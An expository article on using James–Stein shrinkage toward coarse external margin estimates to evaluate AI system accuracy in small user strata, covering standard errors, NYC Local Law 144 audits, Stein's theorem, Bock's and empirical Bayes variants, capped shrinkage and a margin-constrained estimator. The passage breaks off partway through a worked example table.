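# James–Stein shrinkage toward coarse external estimates in the evaluation of AI systems across small user groups

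## Why small user groups are hard to evaluate

Disaggregated evaluation measures an AI system's performance separately for each group of users, or each type of use, instead of reporting one overall score. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, illustrate the need for it with a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. If the system gets every A case right and every B case wrong, its overall accuracy is 90%, and an evaluator who sees only that figure could approve a system that fails everyone in group B. Results by group help people decide whether to adopt or keep a system and help developers find what to fix. The groups need not be demographic. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, include task domains and product lines as well as user segments.

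Many groups of interest have very few test cases. Someone who wants to know how well a system serves Spanish-speaking women over 80 may have only six cases from that group, plus a published figure for women in general from another organisation's evaluation. Six cases are too few to give a reliable estimate, and the published figure may rest on thousands of cases, nearly all of them about other people. James–Stein shrinkage can help combine the two by moving noisy estimates part of the way toward steadier ones.

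### Strata, margins and direct estimates

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) show how small groups can get in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They trained a simple model on US hospital records to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and imagined a hospital that refers the highest-scoring fifth for extra care. Their evaluation set had 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic.

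A *stratum* is a fine-grained group that shares a combination of attributes, such as Hispanic women over 80. A *margin* is a coarser group that shares one attribute and spans several strata, such as all women. The diabetes data has 32 strata, formed from four categories of race and ethnicity, four age bands and two sexes. The strata average about 156 patients each, but 8 have fewer than 10 and nearly half have fewer than 25.

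Accuracy on the margins does not determine accuracy within each stratum. If four strata are equally large and a system is right for 90% of younger women, 70% of older women, 70% of younger men and 90% of older men, its accuracy is exactly 80% on every margin (women, men, younger people and older people). Barocas and colleagues describe a real case from Gender Shades, a study of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs. The software's error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall.

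The evaluator needs an estimate for each stratum, and the obvious one is the average score on that stratum's test cases. If the system is right about five of the six Hispanic women over 80, the estimate is 83%. Kawano and colleagues call this a *direct estimate*, a term from small area estimation, the branch of survey statistics for large surveys with only a few respondents from each district.

### What six cases can show

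The usual measure of how far a direct estimate tends to stray from the truth is its standard error. For an accuracy $\hat\theta$ from $N$ independent cases, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the textbook formula:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}}$$

At an accuracy of 80%, the numerator is 0.16. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The standard interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

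| Cases in the stratum | Standard error | Usual 95% interval around 80% | Patients to draw at random to find that many Hispanic women over 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.3 points | 48% to 112% | 5,000 |
| 60 | 5.2 points | 70% to 90% | 50,000 |
| 600 | 1.6 points | 77% to 83% | 500,000 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times as many cases cuts it only by a factor of about three. The last column applies the stratum's rate in the diabetes sample. At that rate, even the pool of 73,988 hospital admissions from which Herlihy and colleagues drew the sample would contain only about 90 admissions from this stratum. An evaluator can instead recruit people from the rare group. Barocas and colleagues consider this the most flexible approach and by far the most expensive, and note that it puts the burden of taking part on people who may already be disadvantaged.

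The 112% in the table is a sign that the standard method is unreliable with few cases. The method does even worse when the system gets everything right. A system with a true accuracy of 80% will answer all six cases correctly 26% of the time, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator knew the true accuracy exactly. Bowyer and colleagues used simulated evaluations with known answers to measure *coverage*, which is how often intervals contain the true value over repeated samples. Even with 100 cases, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100% and does not shrink to zero width when every answer is correct. For five correct answers out of six, the Wilson interval runs from roughly 44% to 97%, which is wide because six cases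 rule out very little.

The problem gets worse when there are many small strata. Suppose eight strata have six cases each and the system's true accuracy is 80% in all of them. The chance that at least one has an observed accuracy of 50% or less is about 57%. An evaluator who looks for the worst-served group will therefore more often than not find an alarming result, even though the system is equally accurate for every group.

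### Bias, variance and squared error

An estimate's error comes from *variance*, which is how much the estimate changes from one sample to the next, and *bias*, which is how far its average over all possible samples is from the true value. If the evaluator picks cases at random, the direct estimate has no bias, so its error in a small stratum comes entirely from variance.

Estimates can be biased if the sample is not random. Kawano and colleagues took a set of chatbot conversations in which participants had rated every response, sampled the rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, and analysed the result as if it were a random sample. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. An evaluator who mostly grades conversations that drew a complaint has much the same problem.

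The expected squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance, so it measures both on one scale. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system is right for 72% of Hispanic women over 80 and for 80% of all women. The direct estimate from six cases has a variance of 336 squared percentage points, so it typically misses by about 18 points. If the evaluator instead reports the accuracy for all 2,689 women, that figure hardly varies but is 8 points too high. Its expected squared error is about 65, roughly a fifth of the direct estimate's. With 60 cases in the stratum instead of six, the direct estimate's expected squared error would drop to 34, making it the more accurate of the two by this measure.

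Whether to borrow data from people outside a small group depends on how few cases the group has and how much those people differ from it, but the evaluator knows only the number of cases.

### What evaluators do with tiny groups now

Herlihy and colleagues report that, in practice, evaluators either omit very small strata or merge them into a catch-all such as "other". Omitted strata get no estimate. Merging amounts to full borrowing, because every stratum inside "other" gets the same estimate, however much the strata differ.

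New York City has written a version of the first practice into law. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, then divides it by the rate of the most selected group to get an "impact ratio". Selection rates don't measure whether the tool chose well, but small groups cause the same problem. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

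*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits and found that exclusion under the law often removed the impact ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) states that the law systematically excludes several Indigenous and mixed-race communities, which is a little too strong given what auditors still have to publish.

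A percentage is also an odd test of whether a group is large enough to measure. One worked example in the notice has 168 applicants with known sex and ethnicity, including four Pacific Islander women. They make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor must report their impact ratio, which is 0.67 because two of the four scored above the median. If one more had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00. But an auditor with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, whose selection rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm sells audits, want the city to scrap the 2% rule. That would restore the missing ratios, but the ratios for small groups would still be just as noisy.

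The same rule lets an employer rely on an audit that uses other employers' data, but only if the employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. In one of the notice's examples, an employment agency has six months of records, too few for a statistically significant audit, so it adds them to a pool from other users. This method combines individual records without adjusting for differences between employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into its audit.

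### Where coarse outside figures come from

That kind of pooling requires other organisations to share case-by-case records, which are much harder to get than a summary figure. The *internal data* are the evaluator's own test cases, with a known result for each. An *external estimate* is a published or shared summary of someone else's evaluation, which might come from the system's developer, another customer or a public benchmark.

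Developers publish little about how performance differs between groups. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources on how much detail they gave, not on whether they were correct. A grade of 1 means a vague mention, 2 a concrete result and 3 a result with enough method to interpret it. On differences in performance between groups, the developers' average stayed at or below 1 in every quarter from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025. In the paper's table of 16 sampled developers, only Cohere and BigScience averaged 2 or more. Many release reports therefore contain no usable number. Third-party evaluators gave more detail, averaging 2.64 across all the social impacts in the study against 0.77 for developers, but they concentrate on popular models.

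Where outside figures exist, they are usually for margins (groups defined by one attribute) rather than strata (combinations of attributes). Outside evaluators also have too few cases from small groups. Gender Shades found that women with darker skin made up 7.4% of one public face dataset and 4.4% of another, so its researchers built their own. Many datasets also do not record who belongs to which group. Even under Local Law 144, which requires results by sex and ethnicity together, 83% of the published audits lacked this information for some applicants. The number of strata also grows much faster than the number of margins as attributes are added. The diabetes data has 10 margins and 32 strata, and recording one of five languages for each patient would raise these to 15 and 160. Barocas and colleagues observe that it is much easier to design an evaluation around a few prominent groups.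 Even when an outside figure is available, it may not hold for the evaluator's own users.

### Three meanings of "more reliable"

A method that uses external estimates might make the results more reliable in three senses, and it can succeed in one while failing in another.

Shrinkage might lower the total error. Statisticians measure this as the *risk*, the sum of the expected squared errors over all strata, with stated weights. An evaluator who has hundreds of strata and mainly wants the results as a whole to be close to the truth can reasonably aim to lower the risk.

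Requiring lower error in every stratum is much stronger than requiring lower total error. In the earlier example of eight strata with six cases each, if the system's accuracy is 80% in seven strata and 40% in the last, the direct estimates have a total expected squared error of about 2,270 squared points. If the evaluator ignores the test cases and reports an outside figure of 80% for all eight strata, the total drops to 1,600. But all of that error falls on the badly served stratum, which most needed an evaluation, and it is four times the direct estimate's expected squared error of 400 there.

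Smaller errors in point estimates do not guarantee more reliable intervals or decisions. Herlihy and colleagues scored point estimates and intervals separately, and one of the methods they tested produced narrow intervals that missed the true value much more often than their stated level allowed. Decisions can also be unreliable. An evaluator might withdraw a system from any group where its measured accuracy is below 70%. With six cases per group, the evaluator would wrongly withdraw a system whose true accuracy is 80% about 34% of the time, and would keep one whose true accuracy is 60% about 23% of the time. Reporting 80% for every group would prevent all wrongful withdrawals, but the evaluator would then keep the system even in groups where its true accuracy is 60%.

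In the diabetes data, the intervals for the false negative rate (the share of patients returning to hospital whom the model had not referred) were wide and overlapped for most strata. Herlihy and colleagues concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the system served every group equally well, and warned against taking the overlap as proof that it did.

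## What the James–Stein theorem proves

An evaluator with one small stratum and one outside figure would know how to combine them if she knew how far the stratum's true value lies from that figure. Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, works out the best combination and calls it the oracle estimator. It moves the direct estimate toward the outside figure, the *target*, by the fraction

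$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+g^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the direct estimate and $g$ is the true gap. With a standard error of 5 points and a gap of 5 points, the best move is half the distance. With a gap of 20 points it is about 6%.

With three or more strata, the direct estimates together show roughly how far the true values lie from their targets in total. The James–Stein estimator uses that total to set the amount of shrinkage. A single stratum gives too little information to estimate this distance.

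### The formula

Suppose there are $p$ strata. The direct estimate for stratum $i$ is $X_i$ and the true value is $\theta_i$. Each $X_i$ varies around $\theta_i$ with a normal distribution and a known variance $s^2$, which is the same for every stratum, and the estimates are independent. The evaluator chooses a target $m_i$ for each stratum without looking at the data. The total squared distance between the direct estimates and the targets is

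$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{p}(X_i-m_i)^2$$

On average, $D$ exceeds the true total squared gap by $ps^2$, because noise spreads the estimates out. If the true values of 20 strata all equal their targets and each standard error is 5 points, $D$ still averages 500. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator*, used this excess as an informal argument for moving all the estimates toward the target. He then proved that for $p\ge 3$ some other estimator *dominates* the direct estimates, meaning that its risk is no higher for any possible set of true values and is lower for some. An estimator is called admissible if no other dominates it. Stein had expected the direct estimates to be admissible for any number of strata, and his acknowledgements thank two colleagues who "helped break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible".

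James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula:

$$\hat\theta_i = X_i-\frac{(p-2)s^2}{D}\,(X_i-m_i)$$

Every direct estimate moves the same fraction of the way to its target. This fraction is larger when the estimates are closer to their targets overall.

Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, apply the formula to an index of how well patients did after heart bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals. They scale the index so that the state average is about 0 and each hospital's standard error is 1. With 0 as the target, $D$ is 11.62 and the fraction is 8/11.62, or 69%, so the best hospital's score drops from 2.05 to 0.64.

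### Why the total risk falls

The shortest proof uses an identity of Stein's, and the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* sets it out in a few lines. If $X$ is normal with mean $\theta$ and variance $s^2$, then for any reasonably smooth function $g$,

$$E[(X-\theta)\,g(X)]=s^2\,E[g'(X)]$$

The identity comes from integration by parts, because the slope of the normal density at $x$ is $-(x-\theta)/s^2$ times the density itself.

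Now let $Y_i=X_i-m_i$, and suppose the estimator moves each estimate by the fraction $cs^2/D$, with the constant $c$ still to be chosen. The error in stratum $i$ is then $(X_i-\theta_i)-cs^2Y_i/D$. Squaring this, adding up the strata and taking the expected value gives

$$\text{risk}=ps^2-2cs^2\sum_i E\!\left[\frac{(X_i-\theta_i)\,Y_i}{D}\right]+c^2s^4E\!\left[\frac{1}{D}\right]$$

The first term is the risk of the direct estimates. The last term is simple because the $Y_i^2$ add up to $D$. The middle term contains the unknown $\theta_i$, and Stein's identity removes them. The slope of $Y_i/D$ with respect to $X_i$ is $1/D-2Y_i^2/D^2$, and these slopes add up to $(p-2)/D$. So

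$$\text{risk}=ps^2-\big[2c(p-2)-c^2\big]\,s^4E\!\left[\frac{1}{D}\right]$$

The bracket is largest at $c=p-2$, which gives the James–Stein formula and its risk:

$$\text{risk}=ps^2-(p-2)^2s^4E\!\left[\frac{1}{D}\right]$$

Since $1/D$ is always positive, this is below $ps^2$ for every set of true values when $p$ is at least 3. Any $c$ between 0 and $2(p-2)$ also gives a value below $ps^2$.

The "minus 2" is there because the noise in $X_i$ also affects $D$, so setting the amount of shrinkage from the data adds error. With two strata, this added error cancels the whole benefit of shrinking. Stein proved that the direct estimates are admissible for one or two strata, so no other formula can dominate them either.

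The saving depends heavily on the targets. If every stratum's true value equals its target, the average of $1/D$ is $1/((p-2)s^2)$ and the total risk is only $2s^2$, however many strata there are. For 20 strata with standard errors of 5 points, the total risk is then 50 squared points, compared with 500 for the direct estimates. As the gaps between the true values and the targets grow, the risk rises toward 500 but never reaches it, so bad targets make the method nearly useless but don't increase the total risk.

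If the evaluator drops the expectation sign from the formula, she can estimate the risk from her own data. For the ten hospitals, the estimate is $10-64/11.62$, or about 4.5, compared with a risk of 10 for the direct estimates. Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, derived an unbiased estimate of this kind for a general estimator, so statisticians can compare other shrinkage rules in the same way.

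### Choosing the target

If the evaluator has no outside figure, she can shrink toward the average of her own strata. Estimating that average reduces $p-2$ to $p-3$, so the guarantee needs at least four strata, and $D$ becomes the squared distance from the average. Morris and Lysy give the general rule for targets that come from a regression, for example on age band and sex. If the regression has $r$ coefficients, $p-r-2$ replaces $p-2$.

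Otherwise the target has to be independent of the data. An evaluator who looks through several published figures and keeps those closest to her own results breaks this condition. *A Tribute to Charles Stein* (2012), which introduces a set of papers on his work, cites one of them, by Perlman and Chaudhuri, as a cautionary tale about relaxing the condition.

Results from a separate evaluation satisfy the condition. Stein considered shrinking toward the results of an earlier experiment of the same type. If both experiments measure the same true values and $p$ is large, the expected loss is nearly what the evaluator would get from pooling the two with ideal weights, even if she doesn't know how precise the earlier one was. This requires an outside figure for every stratum, not only for margins.

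### Overshooting the target

When $D$ is smaller than $(p-2)s^2$, the fraction exceeds 100% and the estimates move past their targets. With 20 strata and standard errors of 5 points, this happens whenever $D$ is below 450. If $D$ is 300, the fraction is 150%, and a stratum whose direct estimate is 6 points below its target ends up 3 points above it. When all the true values sit at their targets, the estimates overshoot in about 41% of samples.

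The *positive-part* estimator caps shrinkage at 100%. Stein proposed it in 1962, according to *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (2012), and it dominates the original James–Stein estimator. There is no good reason to use the original in practice, though its risk formula is much easier to work with.

An evaluator might also want to ignore the targets completely when her data look very different from them. Maruyama and Takemura (2023), in *Non-minimaxity of debiased shrinkage estimators*, studied rules that shrink when $D$ is small, shrink less as $D$ grows, and return the direct estimates unchanged beyond a cut-off. Under mild conditions, these rules have higher total risk than the direct estimates for some true values, even though they look safer than James–Stein. James–Stein keeps its guarantee because its shrinkage fraction approaches zero but never reaches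 it.

### Accuracy scores are not exactly normal

A stratum with six test cases has only seven possible observed accuracies, from 0/6 to 6/6, and their distribution is far from normal. The variance also depends on the true accuracy, so the evaluator has to estimate the variance.

James and Stein showed that shrinkage loses little of its benefit when the variance is unknown, provided all strata share that variance and the evaluator has a good independent estimate of it. If that estimate has $n$ degrees of freedom, the method keeps $n/(n+2)$ of the reduction in expected squared error it would achieve with a known variance, or 98% when $n$ is 100. They also stated that the direct estimates can still be improved on when the errors are not normal, but they had no formula for that case that they could "seriously recommend".

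The best-known test on real proportions is in Efron and Morris (1975), *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, which used 18 baseball players' batting averages after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the season. A batting average is a success rate, like accuracy, so the example is a fair analogy for strata with 45 test cases each. Efron and Morris transformed the averages to make the variances nearly equal, then shrank them toward the players' common mean. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved 15 of the 18 predictions. This supports using the method with a few dozen cases per stratum, but it provides little evidence about strata with six.

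### Strata of different sizes

Real strata differ in size, and a direct estimate from six cases has about 100 times the variance of one from 600.

In 1975 the statistician M. E. Bock extended the theorem to unequal variances. For independent strata with variances $v_i$, her version replaces $p$ with an effective number of strata:

$$p^*=\frac{\sum_i v_i}{\max_i v_i}$$

Bock's estimator moves each estimate toward its target by the fraction $(p^*-2)/Q$ of the distance between them, where $Q$ is the sum of the squared distances from the targets, each divided by its own variance. The guarantee holds if $p^*$ is greater than 2. Ten strata with 6 cases each and ten with 60 each, all at the same accuracy, have a $p^*$ of 11. But if one stratum has 6 cases and the other 19 have 600 each, $p^*$ is only 1.19, and the condition fails even though there are 20 strata.

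*Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for an estimator that shrinks the strata of an experiment toward observational data. The estimator needs at least four strata, and possibly more if their variances and weights differ a lot. *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (2026) shrinks toward external margins, and its constant has the same form as Bock's, the trace of a matrix minus twice its largest eigenvalue.

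Dividing each stratum's squared error by its variance before summing avoids Bock's condition. The problem then reduces to the equal-variance case, where three strata are enough for the theorem to apply. But this weighting counts errors least in the smallest strata, where accuracy matters most in a disaggregated evaluation.

Moving every estimate by the same fraction also suits unequal strata poorly, since an estimate from six cases needs much more shrinkage than one from 600. Some estimators vary the fraction and keep the guarantee, but they shrink the noisiest estimates least. Tan (2015), in *Improved minimax estimation of a multivariate normal mean under heteroscedasticity*, describes one from 1976, by the statistician James Berger, that shrinks estimates in inverse proportion to their variance. Morris and Lysy call this a defect and say that the guarantee requires it when variances are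 substantially unequal. Tan's own estimator is a compromise that shrinks some strata as Berger's does and the rest as a Bayesian would. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, says that Stein's estimator should not be used when variances are unequal, and that they are unequal in almost all applications.

### The empirical Bayes reading

Morris's alternative justifies shrinkage differently, by assuming that the true values are normally distributed around their targets with variance $A$. If the evaluator knew $A$, the best estimate would move each $X_i$ a fraction $s^2/(s^2+A)$ of the way toward its target. This is the oracle's formula with the stratum's own squared gap replaced by $A$, the typical squared gap between a true value and its target.

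The evaluator doesn't know $A$ but can use $D$ to estimate how much to shrink. Under this model $(p-2)/D$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(s^2+A)$, and substituting it into the formula gives exactly the James–Stein estimator. This approach is called *empirical Bayes* because it uses the data to estimate the distribution of true values, which determines the amount of shrinkage. Having to estimate $A$ increases the risk fairly little. With ten strata and $A$ equal to $s^2$, the textbook chapter puts the risk 20% above that of an evaluator who knows $A$.

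With unequal variances, each stratum has its own shrinkage fraction, $v_i/(v_i+A)$, so the noisiest estimates move most. Efron and Morris applied a version of this to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate was 29% above its expected level, with a standard error of 30 points, and its estimate dropped to 3.5%. The second-highest city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, and its estimate dropped only to 19%, which made it the highest.

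An empirical Bayes estimate with unequal variances has a weaker guarantee than the James–Stein estimator. The James–Stein theorem holds for any fixed set of true values, whether or not they resemble draws from a common distribution. The empirical Bayes estimate is good on average over true values that do follow such a distribution, but it can do worse than the direct estimates for a particular set that doesn't. It is still usually the more sensible choice when strata differ greatly in size, as they normally do in disaggregated evaluation, but the evaluator can't use the theorem to justify it.

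### Who pays for the lower total

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem covers only the total risk across strata. Each direct estimate is admissible on its own, so no method can lower the risk in every stratum for every possible set of true values.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 strata, each with a standard error of 5 points, which is what 64 test cases give at an accuracy of 80%. The target is 80% for every stratum. The system's true accuracy is 80% in 19 strata and 58% in the last. The direct estimates have an expected squared error of 25 in each stratum, or 500 in total. James and Stein's exact risk formula gives a total of 277 for the James–Stein estimates, a drop of 45%. The expected squared error falls from 25 to about 7.5 in each of the 19 strata at 80%, but rises to 134 in the stratum at 58%, which is 5.4 times its original value.

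Nearly all of that increase is bias. The estimates move about half the distance to the target because most of the strata have true accuracies there. The estimate for the badly served stratum moves with them, so its reported accuracy averages about 68% instead of 58%. The positive-part version hardly changes this, since only about 1% of samples would overshoot the target.

The size of the harm depends on how far the odd stratum is from the target:

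| True gap of the odd stratum | Total risk (direct: 500) | Odd stratum (direct: 25) | Each of the other 19 (direct: 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 126 | 69 | 3.0 |
| 22 points | 277 | 134 | 7.5 |
| 40 points | 399 | 108 | 15 |

A very large gap increases $D$ so much that the estimator shrinks everything less. This partly protects the odd stratum but removes much of the benefit for the others. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that James–Stein does much worse than direct estimates for values far from the bulk, and that a few such values sharply reduce the overall gain.

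Stein recognized this problem in 1956. In a rough calculation for large $p$ with one outlier, he found that the outlier's added error can reach $p/4$ times the variance of a direct estimate when the gap is $\sqrt{p}$ standard errors. For 20 strata, that gap is about 22 points, so the example is close to the worst case. He wrote that for some purposes such a concentration of error "may be intolerable", and suggested splitting a large collection of estimates into groups and shrinking each separately. An evaluator could put the strata she already suspects are badly served in their own group, as long as each group is large enough for the theorem to apply.

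The total also counts every stratum equally. In the 22-point example, if the evaluator weights the badly served stratum's squared error a little more than three times as heavily as the others', the direct estimates have the lower risk. Morris and Lysy point out that a statistician can find a dominating estimator for any given set of weights, but it will not generally dominate for a different set. Only the direct estimates are safe under every set of weights. *Weak versus strong dominance of shrinkage estimators* (De Luca and Magnus, 2021) uses a stricter test based on the whole matrix of expected errors instead of its total, and the paradox disappears under that test.

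The empirical Bayes reading offers a partial defence. Morris shows that if the true values are draws from a common distribution, every stratum has the same average risk, which is lower than the direct estimate's. So an evaluator who has no idea which stratum might be unusual can expect shrinkage to improve the estimate for each one. But people often run disaggregated evaluations because they suspect particular groups, such as those with little training data, and for those groups the assumption of a common distribution is hard to defend.

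### Capping the move

Efron and Morris's answer was the *limited translation* estimator, which keeps the James–Stein estimate within a set number of standard errors of the direct estimate.

In the 22-point example, a cap of one standard error (5 points) would limit how far the badly served stratum's estimate moves in nearly every sample. That estimate would be about 5 points too high on average, with a variance of 25, so its expected squared error would be about 50. This is twice the direct estimate's error, compared with 5.4 times without the cap. The other 19 strata would lose very little of the benefit of shrinkage, since it seldom moves their estimates more than 5 points. The total expected squared error would fall from 277 to roughly 200.

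The cap lowers the total here because the outlier accounts for so much of it. When there are no outliers and large moves are mostly correct, the cap loses some of the savings from shrinkage. For the baseball data, Efron and Morris calculated that a cap of 0.68 standard errors reduces the largest possible risk for any one player from 4.60 times the direct estimate's risk to 1.52 times, and keeps 80% of the savings. According to the textbook chapter, a looser cap of one standard error loses only about 10% of the James–Stein advantage in the same data.

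*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a problem with a single unknown value. With a cap of about half a standard error, the risk is 0.42 times that of the direct estimate when the true value equals the target, and at most 1.25 times for any true value. A tighter cap would lower that maximum but also reduce the gain near the target, so the evaluator has to decide how much protection she wants.

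The cap cannot distinguish a player who really is unusual from one who has just had a bad run, and the baseball data include both. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whom they knew from other years to be an exceptional hitter. He hit .400 in his first 45 attempts and .346 for the rest of the season. James–Stein predicted .290, while the version with the 0.68 cap predicted .351. Thurman Munson just had a bad first 45 attempts, hitting .178, and then hit .316. James–Stein predicted .244 for him, which was the worst prediction in the set, and the cap made it worse by lowering it to .218.

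## How coarse external estimates enter the calculation

The James–Stein estimator needs a target for every stratum, but external estimates usually cover only margins. *Data Integration for Estimating Subgroup-Specific Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (Youqi Yang, Walter Dempsey and Bhramar Mukherjee, April 2026) shows how to shrink toward margins. They devised the method for clinical trials, where a drug's effect in a small stratum is as hard to measure as an AI system's accuracy in a small user group.

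### Earlier estimators

In 1991 Edwin Green and William Strawderman used the James–Stein fraction to move unbiased but noisy estimates toward possibly biased estimates of the same quantities. As Rosenman and colleagues explain, this does a little worse than a precision-weighted average when the bias is very small, but its risk stays bounded however large the bias gets. Rosenman and colleagues then adapted the idea to strata with unequal variances, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2023. Both methods require an outside estimate for every stratum.

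In 2024, a team led by the biostatistician Peisong Han dropped that requirement for linear regression. In their method, the outside study supplies only the coefficients of a simpler regression. The analyst fits her detailed regression twice, once freely and once constrained to agree with the simpler one, then shrinks the first fit toward the second. Yang and colleagues do the same for treatment effects in strata.

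### Direct, constrained and combined estimates

In a trial, the direct estimate for a stratum is the average outcome of its treated patients minus that of its untreated patients. Yang and colleagues get the estimates for all strata at once from a regression with a separate effect for each stratum, and prove that these estimates are unbiased.

They then refit the same regression, but require the stratum effects to average to the external margins. Many sets of effects satisfy this condition, and the *constrained estimate* is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. With two attributes of two categories each, the four margins give only three independent conditions, because both attributes' margins average to the same overall effect.

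The final estimate is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the direct estimates is

$$\hat\omega = 1-\frac{\nu}{n\,(\hat\tau_d-\hat\tau_c)'\,W\,(\hat\tau_d-\hat\tau_c)}$$

where $\hat\tau_d$ and $\hat\tau_c$ are the direct and constrained estimates, $n$ is the number of internal cases, $W$ holds the weight of each stratum in the total error, and $\nu$ is a constant that sets the amount of shrinkage. If the formula gives a negative weight, Yang and colleagues use zero. This is the positive-part James–Stein estimator with the constrained estimates as targets. When the two sets of estimates are far apart, the outside figures probably don't fit the internal population, and the direct estimates get nearly all the weight.

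The James–Stein weight changes gradually with the estimated difference between the two sources, rather than switching at a test's threshold. A simpler rule is to test whether the sources differ and combine them if the test finds no difference. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2024), in *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation*, call this "test-then-pool". Its main problem, they write, is that the test rarely detects a difference when the trial is small, so the analyst combines the data even when the outside source is biased.

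### What Theorem 2 requires

Theorem 2 of Yang and colleagues' paper states that the combined estimates, without the cap at zero, never have higher total risk than the direct estimates, whatever the true effects are. It assumes normal errors. It also has a condition on a matrix $P$, which describes how much of the direct estimates' variance the margins can correct and in which directions, weighted by $W$. The trace of $P$ adds up this variance, and $\|P\|$ is essentially the largest amount in any one direction. The condition is

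$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(P)}{\|P\|}>2$$

and $\nu$ must lie between 0 and $2(\mathrm{tr}(P)-2\|P\|)$. The best value is half the upper limit. The ratio is an effective number of directions, like Bock's effective number of strata, and it has to exceed 2 for the same reason.

The ratio can't exceed 2 unless there are at least three independent margins and at least three strata count toward the total error. An overall average isn't enough because it provides only one margin, and a split by sex provides only two. Having three of each is not sufficient in general, contrary to a remark by Yang and colleagues. Han, Li and Taylor, in *Integrating External Summary Information via James-Stein Shrinkage*, have the same condition in their theorem and correctly call the three-dimension rule necessary. Suppose four strata, formed by two attributes, have 6, 60, 60 and 600 cases and equal variance per case. There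 are three independent margins, but if the evaluator weights the four strata equally, the ratio is only about 1.4. Nearly all the correctable variance is in the smallest strata, and no positive $\nu$ satisfies the theorem.

Yang and colleagues' main results weight each stratum by its share of the cases. With equal variance per case, this makes every direction count the same, so the ratio equals the number of independent margins, and three margins are enough. But these weights give the six-case stratum in the four-stratum example less than 1% of the total weight. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson argue that the choice between minimizing total error and minimizing each error separately is pragmatic and depends on a person's goals as well as the evidence. The choice of $W$ is pragmatic in the same way, so an evaluator who mainly cares about the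 smallest groups can't adopt prevalence weights just because they make the theorem apply.

The theorem also treats $\nu$ as known. In practice the analyst calculates it from estimated variances, so the guarantee is only approximate even when the errors are normal.

### The same calculation for AI scores

Yang and colleagues don't apply their estimator to AI evaluation. The version for AI scores below, including its risk figures and worked examples, is a new, unpublished derivation from their formulas.

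An AI evaluation has no treated and untreated groups, so the direct estimates are simply the average scores $y$ of the strata. Let $S$ be their covariance matrix, which has the strata's variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere if the test cases are independent. Let $C$ be the matrix that averages strata into margins, and let $g$ be the external margins. The constrained estimate is

$$y_c = y + SC'(CSC')^{-1}(g-Cy)$$

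The term $g-Cy$ is the difference between the external margins and the evaluator's own, and the matrices in front of it spread that difference over the strata. Of all the sets of scores that match $g$ exactly, $y_c$ is the closest to $y$, as measured by the sum of squared differences, each divided by its stratum's variance.

With $q$ independent margins and errors weighted by $S^{-1}$, the rest of the calculation is short. The evaluator computes

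$$D=(g-Cy)'(CSC')^{-1}(g-Cy)$$

and moves every direct estimate the fraction $(q-2)/D$ of the way to its constrained estimate, up to a maximum of 100%.

Suppose a system answers questions from 200 people in four strata. A much larger outside evaluation reports an accuracy of 81% for women, 81% for men and 82% for younger people, which implies 77% for older people if a fifth of the users are older. The evaluator's own margins are 80%, 79%, 82.5% and 67.5%. With the variance per case that goes with an accuracy of 80%, $D$ is 2.31 and the estimates move 43% of the way:

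| Stratum | Cases | Direct | Constrained | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 80 | 85% | 84% | 84.6% |
| Older women | 20 | 60% | 69% | 63.9% |
| Younger men | 80 | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
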